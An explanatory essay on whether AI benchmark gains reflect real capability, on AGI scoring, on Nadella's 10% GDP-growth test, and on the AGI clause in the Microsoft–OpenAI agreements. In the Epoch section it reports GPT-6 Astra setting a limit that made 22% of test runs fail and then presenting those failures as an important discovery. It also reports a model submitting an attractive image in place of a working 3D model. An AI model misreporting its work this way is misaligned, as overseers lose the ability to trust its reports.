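Benchmark gaming doesn't explain this rise well. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them. With about 240 projects, luck would typically move a score of 41% by no more than six points, so picking the best of several tries couldn't produce a gain of nearly 39 points. A company could train its models on similar projects bought from freelancers, but the benchmark covers 23 kinds of work, and a model that had learned to do them well would have learned skills that clients pay for.

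A better test setup explains part of the increase. The original spending limit was $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety raised this to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and gave each agent up to 24 hours. It also added a second agent to criticise the first one's work as a demanding client would, so that the first could revise it. The 2.5% score from October 2025 may therefore understate what the models of that time could have done. Still, customers can use these methods too, so the gain in what AI systems can do is real even where the model itself did not improve.

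Human judges are essential. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its scores matched those of human judges on older models. The automated judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human judges, and gave Claude Opus 4.8 more than double its human score. In a bathroom redesign project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current AI systems are not good at using 3D software.

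The 41.3% is not the share of remote work that AI can do, because the test leaves out jobs that involve talking to clients or working in a team. Oddly, agents do no worse on projects that took people longer. They finish in minutes some coding work that would take a person hours, but can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

Epoch's staff got less encouraging results when they tried AI on their own jobs. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the work by the standards they use for employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the test runs could not return an answer, then reported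 these failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a new group of six models. None met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

Even without cheating, a gap remains between benchmark scores and useful work. An answer that is two-thirds right earns two-thirds of the marks on many tests, but an employer has to find and fix the other third. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

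### Proofs of open problems

An unsolved mathematical problem has no published answer for a model to memorise. Mathematicians can also write out every step of a proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, and have a program check that each one follows from what came before.

In early November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about how far quantum computers can outpace ordinary ones. Its research system, using an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, as The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The proof checker Lean certified the proof, and Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, wrote that human experts had gone through and understood it. On 4 December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré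 conjecture, a major problem in topology, and proved the main result in Lean.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours. The model did not have to discover the proof, which Andrew Wiles completed in the 1990s, but the proof is over a hundred pages long and relies on a great deal of other mathematics. The model also solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

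These results have limits as evidence. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written in Lean, but people still have to check that this is the statement mathematicians care about. Companies also publicise their successes more than their failures, so the proofs show that AI can solve some very hard problems but not how often it succeeds. This is a bit like publishing the best of 27 ratings, which overstates how good a model is, except that a proof is valid even if the model was lucky to find it.

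On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to AI companies chasing famous problems as a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao and the other signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems. But they say that this practice harms mathematics, and that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

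Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy for progress in mathematics because it usually took new ideas, which other mathematicians could then learn and use. That may no longer happen if a company produces a proof and moves on to the next problem. Like Nadella, the medallists object to companies picking impressive targets for themselves, but they assume the AI's ability is real.

### Attempts to turn AGI into a score

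Dan Hendrycks and colleagues scored AI models against their definition of AGI on a percentage scale, where 100% means matching a well-educated adult in all ten areas of ability. Kahn reports that GPT-5 scored 57%, the highest of the models they tested. The much older GPT-4 scored 27%.

The percentage is an average in which each area counts for a tenth, so strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. A system with perfect marks in nine areas and zero in the tenth would score 90%. If the tenth were the ability to form new long-term memories, that system could not learn a job over time, and few people would call it 90% of the way to AGI. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a formula that penalises uneven profiles, which lowers GPT-5's score from 57% to about 24% on the same test results.

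Google DeepMind's proposal avoids this problem because a high score on one of its ten faculties can't make up for a low score on another. But half of those faculties were hard to measure when the proposal came out, and DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for outside researchers to build tests for the five where existing ones were weakest.

Any such score also has the faults of the tests that go into it, and companies would game it more if they began to compete on it. Huang's forecast that AI would soon do well on every test people take has the same problems.

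Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, relied on his own judgement instead of a score to assess the model Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by that standard, since it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He finds these gaps harder to describe than those of older models because they are no longer simple errors. He also notes that his definition excludes most actual jobs, because it leaves out physical work and dealing with people.

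### How far the charge holds

The charge of benchmark gaming was largely right in February 2025, though most of the evidence for it came later. Companies were testing private versions of their models on Chatbot Arena that month. Eight months later, the best agents still failed at least 97% of the freelance projects, so high exam scores were a poor guide to whether a model could do a job.

By December 2026 the charge that benchmark scores overstate what AI can do had become much weaker. It still applies to small leads on public tests, particularly old ones whose answers have been online for years. But memorisation doesn't explain the past year's progress, because models can't memorise private projects or proofs that nobody has found yet. Someone who dismissed all benchmark results in early 2025 would have been right about many of the scores but would have badly underestimated the progress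 that followed.

Nadella's objection to AGI announcements has held up better than his description of them as "benchmark hacking". Fable 5.2 comes close to AGI by Mollick's definition but fails most of the freelance projects it was tested on. A company with a model like that could therefore announce AGI without inflating any scores.

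## Nadella's proposal to judge AI by 10 per cent economic growth

Instead of AGI milestones, Nadella proposed judging AI by whether gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all goods and services an economy produces, grows by 10% a year. He mixed up some of the numbers, and his comparison with the Industrial Revolution is wrong as he stated it. The idea itself is harder to dismiss, because no AI company can simply declare that the economy has grown.

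### What Nadella asked for

Nadella told Patel that rich countries have "2% growth and if you adjust for inflation it's zero". He wanted growth like that of the Industrial Revolution, which to him meant "10%, 7%, developed world, inflation-adjusted, growing at 5%". A few sentences later, his benchmark was "the world growing at 10%".

The 2% is "real" growth, which means it is already adjusted for inflation, while "nominal" growth includes rising prices. The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts real growth in the advanced economies at 1.9% in 2025.

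Nadella probably meant that rich countries should reach growth of 7% to 10% in nominal terms and 5% in real terms. With inflation at 2%, nominal growth of 7% is real growth of about 5%. But 10% for the whole world is a much harder target. If rich countries reached real growth of 5% and developing countries stayed at their 2025 rate of 4.4%, the world would still grow by less than 5%.

A month later, he gave a simpler version at the annual meeting of the venture capital firm Madrona. According to Madrona's transcript, *Inside Microsoft’s AI Bet* (2025), his formula for saying that AGI has arrived is that "the developed world is growing at 10%". He was now using growth to define AGI, whereas in February he had offered it as an alternative to AGI milestones.

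He also said the idea came from considering how AI spending could pay off. If a company spends $100 billion on data centres and wants to make about $100 billion a year from them, its customers will only pay that much if they get several times as much value. Nadella didn't think they could get it without widespread economic growth. He added that investors and the public would give companies "social permission" to spend this much only if productivity rose across many industries.

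That is a good argument for expecting some effect on growth, but it doesn't lead to 10%. If customers need $5 of value for every $1 they pay, the $100 billion investment has to create $500 billion of value a year, which is about 0.4% of world output. Ten such investments would have to create about 4%. Output would have to rise by that amount once and stay there, rather than rise by it every year.

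### What growth of 10% would mean

Small differences in growth rates lead to large differences in output over time, because growth compounds. At an annual growth rate of g, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. The figures below start from the IMF's April 2026 estimate of $126.3 trillion for world output that year, and exclude inflation.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Added to world output in the first year | Size after 35 years |
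|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | $2.5 trillion | 2 times |
| 5% | 14 | $6.3 trillion | 5.5 times |
| 7% | 10 | $8.8 trillion | 11 times |
| 10% | 7 | $12.6 trillion | 28 times |

The IMF expected world output, measured at market exchange rates, to grow by 2.6% in 2027, or about $3.3 trillion. Growth of 10% would add nearly four times as much.

Individual countries have grown this fast. China averaged 8.3% a year from 2008 to 2017, partly by adopting machinery and methods that richer countries already had. Guyana grew by 43.8% in 2024, thanks to newly discovered oil. But the richest countries have no richer ones to copy, and oil discoveries can't raise growth that much for the whole world. World growth reached 6.7% in 2021, though only because output had fallen by 2.7% the year before, during the pandemic. To be usable, Nadella's benchmark would therefore have to require fast growth over several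 years.

Patel doubted that the world could reach 10% growth without AGI. He put all human wages at around $60 trillion a year, and argued that AI could add tens of trillions only if it automated or supplemented labour on a huge scale. If he is right, such growth would be a consequence of AGI and would appear some time after it.

### The comparison with the Industrial Revolution

Nadella told Madrona that 10% "may have been the peak of industrial revolution". Economic historians put British growth far lower. *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry, 2022) estimates that output per head rose by only 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870, which it calls "not particularly fast". At that rate, output per head takes about 145 years to double. Total output grew faster because the population was also growing, but its growth peaked at only 2% to 3% a year.

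Output per worker followed a similar pattern. Its annual growth was less than 0.4% from 1770 to 1830 and reached about 0.8% only by 1860, according to a summary of the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's work by ITIF (2020), a technology think tank. A later review of the evidence, *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021), describes a gradual acceleration and rejects the idea of a "take-off".

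If AI only has to match the growth of the Industrial Revolution, rich countries passed that test long before ChatGPT. Their output per head grew by 1.6% in 2025, more than three times the rate in industrialising Britain.

Nadella's comparison would be better if it measured how much growth sped up, which is what made the Industrial Revolution remarkable. British output per head had grown by 0.13% a year in the six centuries before 1700, and during the Industrial Revolution it grew nearly four times as fast. If AI sped up growth in today's rich countries by the same factor, their output per head would grow by about 6% a year. That would be revolutionary, and it is close to the lower figures Nadella mentioned to Patel.

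The same history suggests that growth is a poor early test of a new technology. Productivity took off only from about 1820, well after the first factories, according to the Economics Observatory. The new methods were concentrated in industries such as cotton and iron, which were at first too small to affect national figures. Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning frame in 1769, but factories would still have failed Nadella's test three decades later.

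### Why growth could lag behind ability

Nadella expects companies to take years to reorganise around AI. The economic historian Paul David described a precedent in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In late nineteenth-century American factories, one big steam engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. When owners first switched to electricity, many just replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, and gained little. The large gains came in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

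The way statisticians measure output can make such a delay look worse. Suppose 50 people at an insurance company spend a year redesigning how it handles claims, so that AI agents can do most of the work. The new procedures are worth a lot to the company, but GDP doesn't count them as output, so the 50 employees seem to have produced nothing that year. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that measured productivity therefore tends to be too low while companies adapt to a new technology, and too high later, when the hidden investment pays off.

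Even a company that has finished adapting can run into bottlenecks. Suppose a firm spends 50 hours of labour on each kitchen it fits, with 30 hours going to design, orders and paperwork and 20 to physical work in the customer's house. If AI makes the desk work ten times as fast, that work takes 3 hours and the whole job takes 23. The firm can then fit about 2.2 times as many kitchens with the same amount of labour, provided that its designers are willing to retrain as fitters.

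If a new model makes the desk work ten times faster again, that part falls from 3 hours to 18 minutes, but the whole job only falls from 23 hours to just over 20. Output rises by only 13%, even though the second improvement in AI was as large as the first. Even if the desk work took no time, each kitchen would still need 20 hours, so the firm could never do more than 2.5 times its original number of kitchens.

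If the whole economy were like this firm, AI could multiply output by 2.5 at most until robots could do the physical work. Equally capable AI could then produce different growth rates, depending on how quickly firms adopted it. If adoption took ten years, the economy would grow by an extra 9.6% a year, roughly Nadella's 10%. If it took thirty years, the economy would grow by an extra 3.1% a year.

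Growth also depends on courts and voters, as Nadella's remarks to Patel about liability and wages imply. A country that let AI diagnose patients and sign contracts could grow much faster than a neighbour that banned both, even if the two countries used the same model.

### What economists expect

Economists disagree about AI and growth by enormous amounts, mostly because they make different assumptions about how much human work it can take over.

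Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize in economics later that year, gave the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He calculated the gain in productivity by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average saving on those tasks. About 20% of tasks were exposed to AI, and companies would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with early AI assistants suggested an overall cost saving of about 14.4%. So:

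0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

That is a gain of 0.66% over a whole decade, or less than 0.07% a year. Nobody would notice it in the growth figures.

This is now best read as an estimate for the chatbots of 2023. Acemoglu based it on experiments in which people used AI to help with writing, programming or customer service, and he didn't consider agents like today's, which can finish some freelance projects on their own. If AI instead affected half of all tasks and halved their cost, the same formula would give a gain of 25% over ten years, or about 2.3% a year. That would more than double growth in the rich countries but still fall short of even Nadella's 5%. The formula is also unreliable for changes this large, since it is an approximation meant for small ones.

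Acemoglu's estimate depends heavily on its inputs. In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published figures into his formula and got a median gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times his result.

Much faster growth becomes possible if AI replaces human labour altogether. In standard models, a country that keeps adding machines gets less and less out of each new one, because it runs out of people to work with them. That limit disappears if AI and robots can do all the work. Output then grows at the rate

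g = sA − δ

Here s is the share of output that goes into building more machines, A is how much output a dollar's worth of machines produces in a year, and δ is the share of machines that wears out each year. If the economy invests a quarter of its output, each dollar of machines produces a dollar of output, and 15% of them wear out, growth is 0.25 × 1 − 0.15 = 0.10, or 10% a year. Growth stays at that rate because the economy never runs short of workers. If the machines also do research and improve their own designs, A rises and growth speeds up.

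A dollar of output per dollar of machines is a high assumption. Today's capital, which includes buildings and roads as well as machines, produces only about a third of that. If A were one third, the economy in this example would shrink. Full automation by itself therefore doesn't guarantee fast growth, because the machines also have to be cheap relative to what they produce.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined the case for such growth and nine arguments against it, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They concluded that AI able to replace human labour broadly could plausibly make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, but that nobody should be very confident of it. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had reached a compatible result in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model,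 growth can accelerate without limit if machines take over every task, but a few essential tasks that machines do badly can hold back everything else.

Acemoglu and the explosive-growth economists are mostly answering different questions. He assumes that AI helps with a small share of tasks over ten years, while they assume that it can do nearly all of them. Both would agree that 10 per cent growth is out of reach while important physical work still needs people.

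More recent official and academic forecasts are closer to Acemoglu's. In September 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expected generative AI to raise American output by 1.5% by 2035 and by nearly 3% by 2055. In April 2026 the IMF forecast that growth in the advanced economies would slow to 1.5% by 2031. Its October forecast for 2026 and 2027 assumed that the boom in demand for AI would moderate, according to the Associated Press report *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026). None of these forecasts supports the idea that 10% growth is coming, but forecasters who start from past trends would be slow to see it if it were.

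### Growth and productivity in 2026

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the government's Bureau of Economic Analysis in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Output rose by about 1.1% during the quarter, which would amount to 4.3% growth if the same pace continued for a year.

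That is fast for a rich country, but single quarters vary a lot. A chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth of only 0.2% at the end of 2025. The IMF expected the American economy to grow by 2.3% in 2026. It expected world growth to slow from 3.5% in 2025 to 3.1% in 2026.

Nadella's muddle over inflation affects how close his target looks. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 6.2% in nominal terms in the third quarter, so the United States had nearly reached his 7% if that figure included inflation. But if the target is real growth of 10% for the whole world, the world was less than a third of the way there.

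Productivity, meaning output per hour of work, should be better evidence of whether people are using AI well. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Over the year to that quarter it rose 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is faster than in the 2010s but about average since the Second World War. AI may have contributed, but this figure alone doesn't show that a major new technology has arrived.

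Nadella also predicted at Madrona that the gains from AI would reach the whole globe at the same time, unlike those of the Industrial Revolution. So far they haven't. The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported AI equipment, as Kurtenbach reports, and 32 countries produce 95% of the world's growth, down from 54 in April, partly because the war in the Middle East made energy more expensive. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) reports that AI investment is helping to offset the damage, but mainly in places that build data centres or make the parts for them.

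### Construction counts as growth

GDP includes whatever an economy builds, whether or not anyone uses it. When a company builds a data centre, the building and the computers count as investment straight away, so growth goes up in the year of construction even if customers never come.

GDP measures what a country makes, so statisticians subtract imports from total spending. Suppose an American company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on chips from Asia. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $60 million, so American GDP rises by only $40 million. The other $60 million counts towards GDP in the countries that made the chips.

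AI's share of recent growth is hard to state in one number. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated in 2025 that computer equipment and software made up about 4% of American GDP but accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of that year. He noted that the economy would not necessarily have stood still without the AI boom, since interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have invested more.

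The third quarter of 2026 shows the same difficulty. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) describes the first estimate, in which investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4%. Home building fell by 3.3% because data centres were competing with it. A Chinese-language report, *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026), gives the revised growth of business investment as 16.1%. Business investment is about a seventh of the American economy, so that would add a little over two percentage points to growth. But trade subtracted 3.21 points, which the report links to imports of chips and servers for data centres. Some of the investment and some of the imports had nothing to do with AI, so it isn't clear how much AI construction added to American growth after subtracting imports.

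Taiwan, where much of this hardware comes from, had an economy 12.4% larger in real terms at the end of 2025 than a year before, according to the IMF. The IMF counts Taiwan as an advanced economy, so a developed country has already grown by more than 10% in a year during the AI boom. But that growth came largely from selling equipment, so it isn't evidence that AI makes its users more productive.

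Nadella anticipated this problem, telling Patel straight after giving his figures that "it can't just be supply-side". But the measure he proposed, GDP, doesn't separate building AI from benefiting from it.

### Free services and the question of credit

GDP also leaves out most of what people get for free. If someone uses a free chatbot to draft a simple will instead of paying a lawyer $300 for an equally good one, the $300 disappears from GDP, though the customer is better off. GDP could miss much of AI's value to consumers in this way, and much of its value to science, since a mathematical proof adds nothing to GDP when a company gives it away.

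The benefits of AI that GDP leaves out are probably too small to amount to a boom. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI had been worth $97 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they paid for it, or about 0.3% of the country's GDP. They asked people how much money they would want in return for giving it up for a month. The amount must have grown since, as AI has become more useful and popular, but it would have to be about thirty times as large to reach 10% of GDP, and then grow by as much again every year.

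Growth also doesn't show what any particular company has achieved. Suppose growth in the rich countries rises from 2% to 5% at a time when businesses are using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the war in the Middle East has also ended and oil is cheap again. Statisticians couldn't work out how much of the extra growth came from each AI company and how much came from cheaper oil. So Microsoft couldn't use Nadella's formula to determine whether OpenAI had reached AGI, which its contract with OpenAI required somebody to decide.

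### Danger could come before growth

Growth at Nadella's rate of 10 per cent requires millions of people to change how they work and companies to redesign their procedures. AI might cause harm before any of that happens, if a single criminal group has a model that is good at breaking into computers, or a single lab loses control of a system it hasn't released.

The figures also arrive too late to serve as a warning. If a much better model had come out on 1 July 2026, the first estimate of growth for that quarter would have appeared on 29 October. A month later the BEA raised that estimate by 0.9 percentage points, which is more than Aghion and Bunel's estimate of AI's yearly effect.

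Some disasters would even reduce growth. The pandemic cut world output by 2.7% in 2020. If AI helped someone cause a similar pandemic, output would fall, and AGI would look further away by Nadella's benchmark.

Nadella proposed growth as a test of whether AI is living up to its promises, and never suggested using it to decide whether a model is safe. This is a fair defence of what he told Patel, but a weaker one of what he told Madrona, when he used growth to say when AGI has arrived. Many people expect AGI to call for new laws and precautions. A government that waited for AGI before introducing them, and used Nadella's formula to decide whether it had arrived, could act years too late.

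### What is good about the growth test

Despite these faults, the growth test avoids the problem that led Nadella to propose it. A company can game a benchmark or pick a convenient definition of AGI, but it has no such control over GDP. Government statisticians compile the figures from surveys, tax records and customs data, and they have no stake in which AI company succeeds. They also measure the economy twice, by adding up spending and income separately, so they can check one total against the other. For the third quarter of 2026, the BEA found that real spending had grown at an annual rate of 4.3% and real incomes at 4.4%.

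The size of the economy also makes the measure hard to fake. American GDP is more than $30 trillion a year, so raising it by 1 per cent takes over $300 billion of output, which is more than any company could fabricate. But the AI industry as a whole can spend that much on construction, so a high GDP figure isn't enough by itself.

A better test would measure productivity in the industries that buy AI. Nadella came close to proposing this at Madrona when he asked for "broad sectoral productivity gains", meaning gains across many parts of the economy. If AI agents can do a large share of office work, then insurers, accountants and software companies should be producing much more per hour, whatever is happening in construction. Manufacturing is a less promising place to look because so much of the work is physical, and its productivity rose at an annual rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter.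 An accountant's output is harder to measure than a car factory's, so the figures would be rough. But an AI company would find them about as hard to fake as GDP, and it couldn't raise them by building another data centre.

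## The AGI clause in the Microsoft–OpenAI agreements, 2019 to 2026

Nadella dismissed self-declared AGI milestones in February 2025. At the time, Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's technology stopped at AGI, so Microsoft could have lost a great deal if OpenAI had declared that it had reached AGI. The two companies rewrote this AGI clause more than once, and they appear to have dropped it in April 2026.

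Microsoft and OpenAI published some of the terms themselves. For the rest, the public has to rely on court exhibits, testimony and press reports, which don't always agree. To compare the versions of the clause, suppose OpenAI builds a coding agent that outperforms the best human programmers and declares that it has reached AGI. The effect on Microsoft depends on who decides whether that is true and which of Microsoft's rights end if it is.

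### 2019: a licence that stopped at AGI

In 2019 OpenAI needed a lot of money for computing power. That July it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested $1 billion. OpenAI (2019) explained that building a product was the obvious way to raise money but would have changed its focus. It would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for turning them into products.

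The limit suited OpenAI's structure. A non-profit controlled the company, and its mission was to make AGI benefit all of humanity, which is hard to reconcile with licensing AGI to one corporation. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that the purpose of licensing was to pay for building AGI. He said OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, so by his account Microsoft had no guarantee of a license to all of OpenAI's pre-AGI technology.

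The announcement described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one human. It didn't say who would decide when OpenAI had built one.

The contract stayed secret for almost seven years, until it became public in the spring of 2026 as an exhibit in a lawsuit by Elon Musk. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission and Microsoft of helping it. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement defines AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI's Charter. It therefore has the same weakness as the Charter, because nobody had settled how to measure "most economically valuable work".

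OpenAI's board had the power to apply this definition. The Information, a technology news site, reports that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030 unless the board decided that the AI could outsmart humans. Nadella's complaint about "self-claiming" fits this arrangement, because OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's rights by its own judgement.

Accounts differ on how Microsoft's executives viewed the clause in 2019. The Information reports that they had few reservations, since people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Futurism, summarising a Wall Street Journal article, reports that some executives never wanted the clause and thought it "arbitrary and unenforceable", but that Microsoft was too far behind in AI to refuse.

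Internal emails that GeekWire found among the court documents make both accounts believable. In early 2018 Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, wrote that he had seen no sign of an "immediate breakthrough in AGI" when he visited OpenAI the year before. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models. Someone who thought AGI was remote and Google was an immediate threat would have seen giving up the rights to AGI as a minor concession.

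Under the 2019 terms, OpenAI's board decides on that Monday whether the coding agent is AGI. It shouldn't qualify by the contract's definition, because programming is a small part of all economically valuable work. But if the board says it does, Microsoft has to accept the decision or go to court. Going by the announcement's wording, Microsoft keeps its licence to the older models but has no right to the new agent or anything that follows. Willison describes the clause more broadly, as voiding Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. Even the narrower reading would hurt Microsoft, because its Copilot products would run on ageing models while OpenAI sold better ones.

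### 2023: the $100 billion test

In March 2021, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in OpenAI. It didn't disclose this until January 2023, when it announced a further $10 billion. The 2023 agreement introduced the financial definition of AGI. The public learned of it only in December 2024, when The Information reported on documents OpenAI had given investors. As Willison quotes the report, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled. That maximum was about $100 billion.

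This makes more sense as a contract term than as a definition of intelligence. OpenAI had a "capped-profit" structure, under which each investor could earn up to a limit and the non-profit would get the rest. A system that could earn the full amount would let OpenAI pay off the early investors and keep AGI for its mission without cheating them. The finance columnist Matt Levine imagined the result in 2023, in a passage that Willison quotes: OpenAI's board writes the investors a cheque for their capped return, says "bye" and goes back to working for humanity.

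Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote in 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and so neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", according to GeekWire. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) gives figures from the trial. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board put its target return at $92 billion on $13 billion invested, about seven times its money. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk's side, said OpenAI would have to make $275 billion to pay all its investors their targets. Neither the $92 billion nor the $275 billion matches the reported $100 billion, which may cover a different group of investors.

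The targets also grew by 20% a year from 2025, so Microsoft's would have doubled in less than four years. No public document shows whether the AGI threshold grew with them. If it did, a model capable of earning $150 billion would have counted as AGI in 2025, when the threshold was $100 billion or slightly more, but not in 2029, when the threshold would have passed $200 billion.

The word "ability" causes another problem. OpenAI needed systems that could earn the money, even if they hadn't earned it yet, so somebody had to forecast the profits. That forecast depends on prices, competitors and the cost of computing as well as on the model. An optimist at OpenAI could have claimed early on that the company met the test. Microsoft could have replied that OpenAI was losing money and, as The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reports, didn't expect its first annual profit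 until 2029.

Accounts differ on whether the profit test replaced the old definition. Willison's quotation implies that it did. The Decoder describes profit as an added requirement, so a system had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and also be able to produce the returns. Futurism describes a separate category, "sufficient AGI", which OpenAI could declare on the basis of profit. If Futurism is right, the board also kept its original power to declare AGI on other grounds.

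The reports also conflict about what Microsoft would lose under the clause. According to The Decoder, a source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, AGI or not. Luciano-Adams likewise reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said Microsoft's access under the 2023 deal included AGI. But Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reports that Microsoft's initial agreements gave it no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI, and that the 2025 restructuring added one. The companies' October 2025 announcement supports this second account. It says Microsoft's rights "now" include "models post-AGI", which suggests that the 2023 deal did not cover them.

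Under the 2023 terms, the coding agent would have to meet a $100 billion profit threshold. If OpenAI expected it to earn $10 billion in profit a year, reaching the threshold would take ten years, and Microsoft could dispute every assumption behind that forecast. If the agent fell short, Microsoft would lose nothing unless the board could still use the 2019 definition of AGI, in which case Microsoft would be exposed to the same loss as before.

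Microsoft had meanwhile gained some influence over who sat on that board. In November 2023 the board fired Altman, Microsoft offered to hire him and his staff, and Altman was back within days. Nadella then gave his opinion of candidates for a new board. He told the court that he had objected to two because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, as GeekWire reports, and one person he suggested later joined. Nadella said that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board was free to ignore them. His influence made a declaration of AGI against Microsoft's interests less likely, but it didn't give Microsoft control over one, because the new directors still had a duty to the non-profit's mission.

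### The 2025 negotiations

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would unwind its capped-profit structure, which it couldn't do without Microsoft's approval. Under the 2019 deal, investors who had contributed a majority of the money had to approve "Major Decisions", and Microsoft's 85% share gave it a veto. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft corporate-deals executive, testified that the veto covered OpenAI's plan to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission.

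Each company therefore had leverage over the other, since Microsoft could block the restructuring and OpenAI could threaten to declare AGI. The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause. According to the summary in OODA Loop's *OpenAI Microsoft rift hinges on how smart AI can get*, Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella had expressed doubt that anyone could reach such a benchmark. That doubt is stronger than any he expressed to Patel in February.

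OpenAI's executives had also discussed how they might declare AGI. One idea, according to Futurism's summary of the same newspaper's reporting, was to release a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer and call it AGI. These accounts do not show that the executives decided to declare it. The two companies responded with a joint statement saying that talks were ongoing and that they were optimistic.

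The threat would have been useful to OpenAI even if it never meant to carry it out. Microsoft could have sued, and Futurism notes that the fight might have been long, but in the meantime Microsoft would have been selling products without knowing whether it could use OpenAI's next model. OpenAI also had a lot to lose from a lawsuit, since it would have been fighting its largest investor while asking for that investor's consent.

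Microsoft and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding on 11 September 2025 and gave themselves 45 days to settle the details. They announced the final deal on 28 October, two days after the deadline.

### October 2025: the expert panel

Under the new agreement OpenAI could still declare AGI, but the declaration would not affect the main payments and research rights until an independent expert panel verified it. TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* called the verification requirement one of the most important changes in the contract.

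Microsoft and OpenAI's joint announcement of 28 October also separated rights that the old clause had grouped together. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", which the announcement doesn't define. This access removed the worst danger for Microsoft, because Copilot could keep using OpenAI's best commercial models whatever the panel found.

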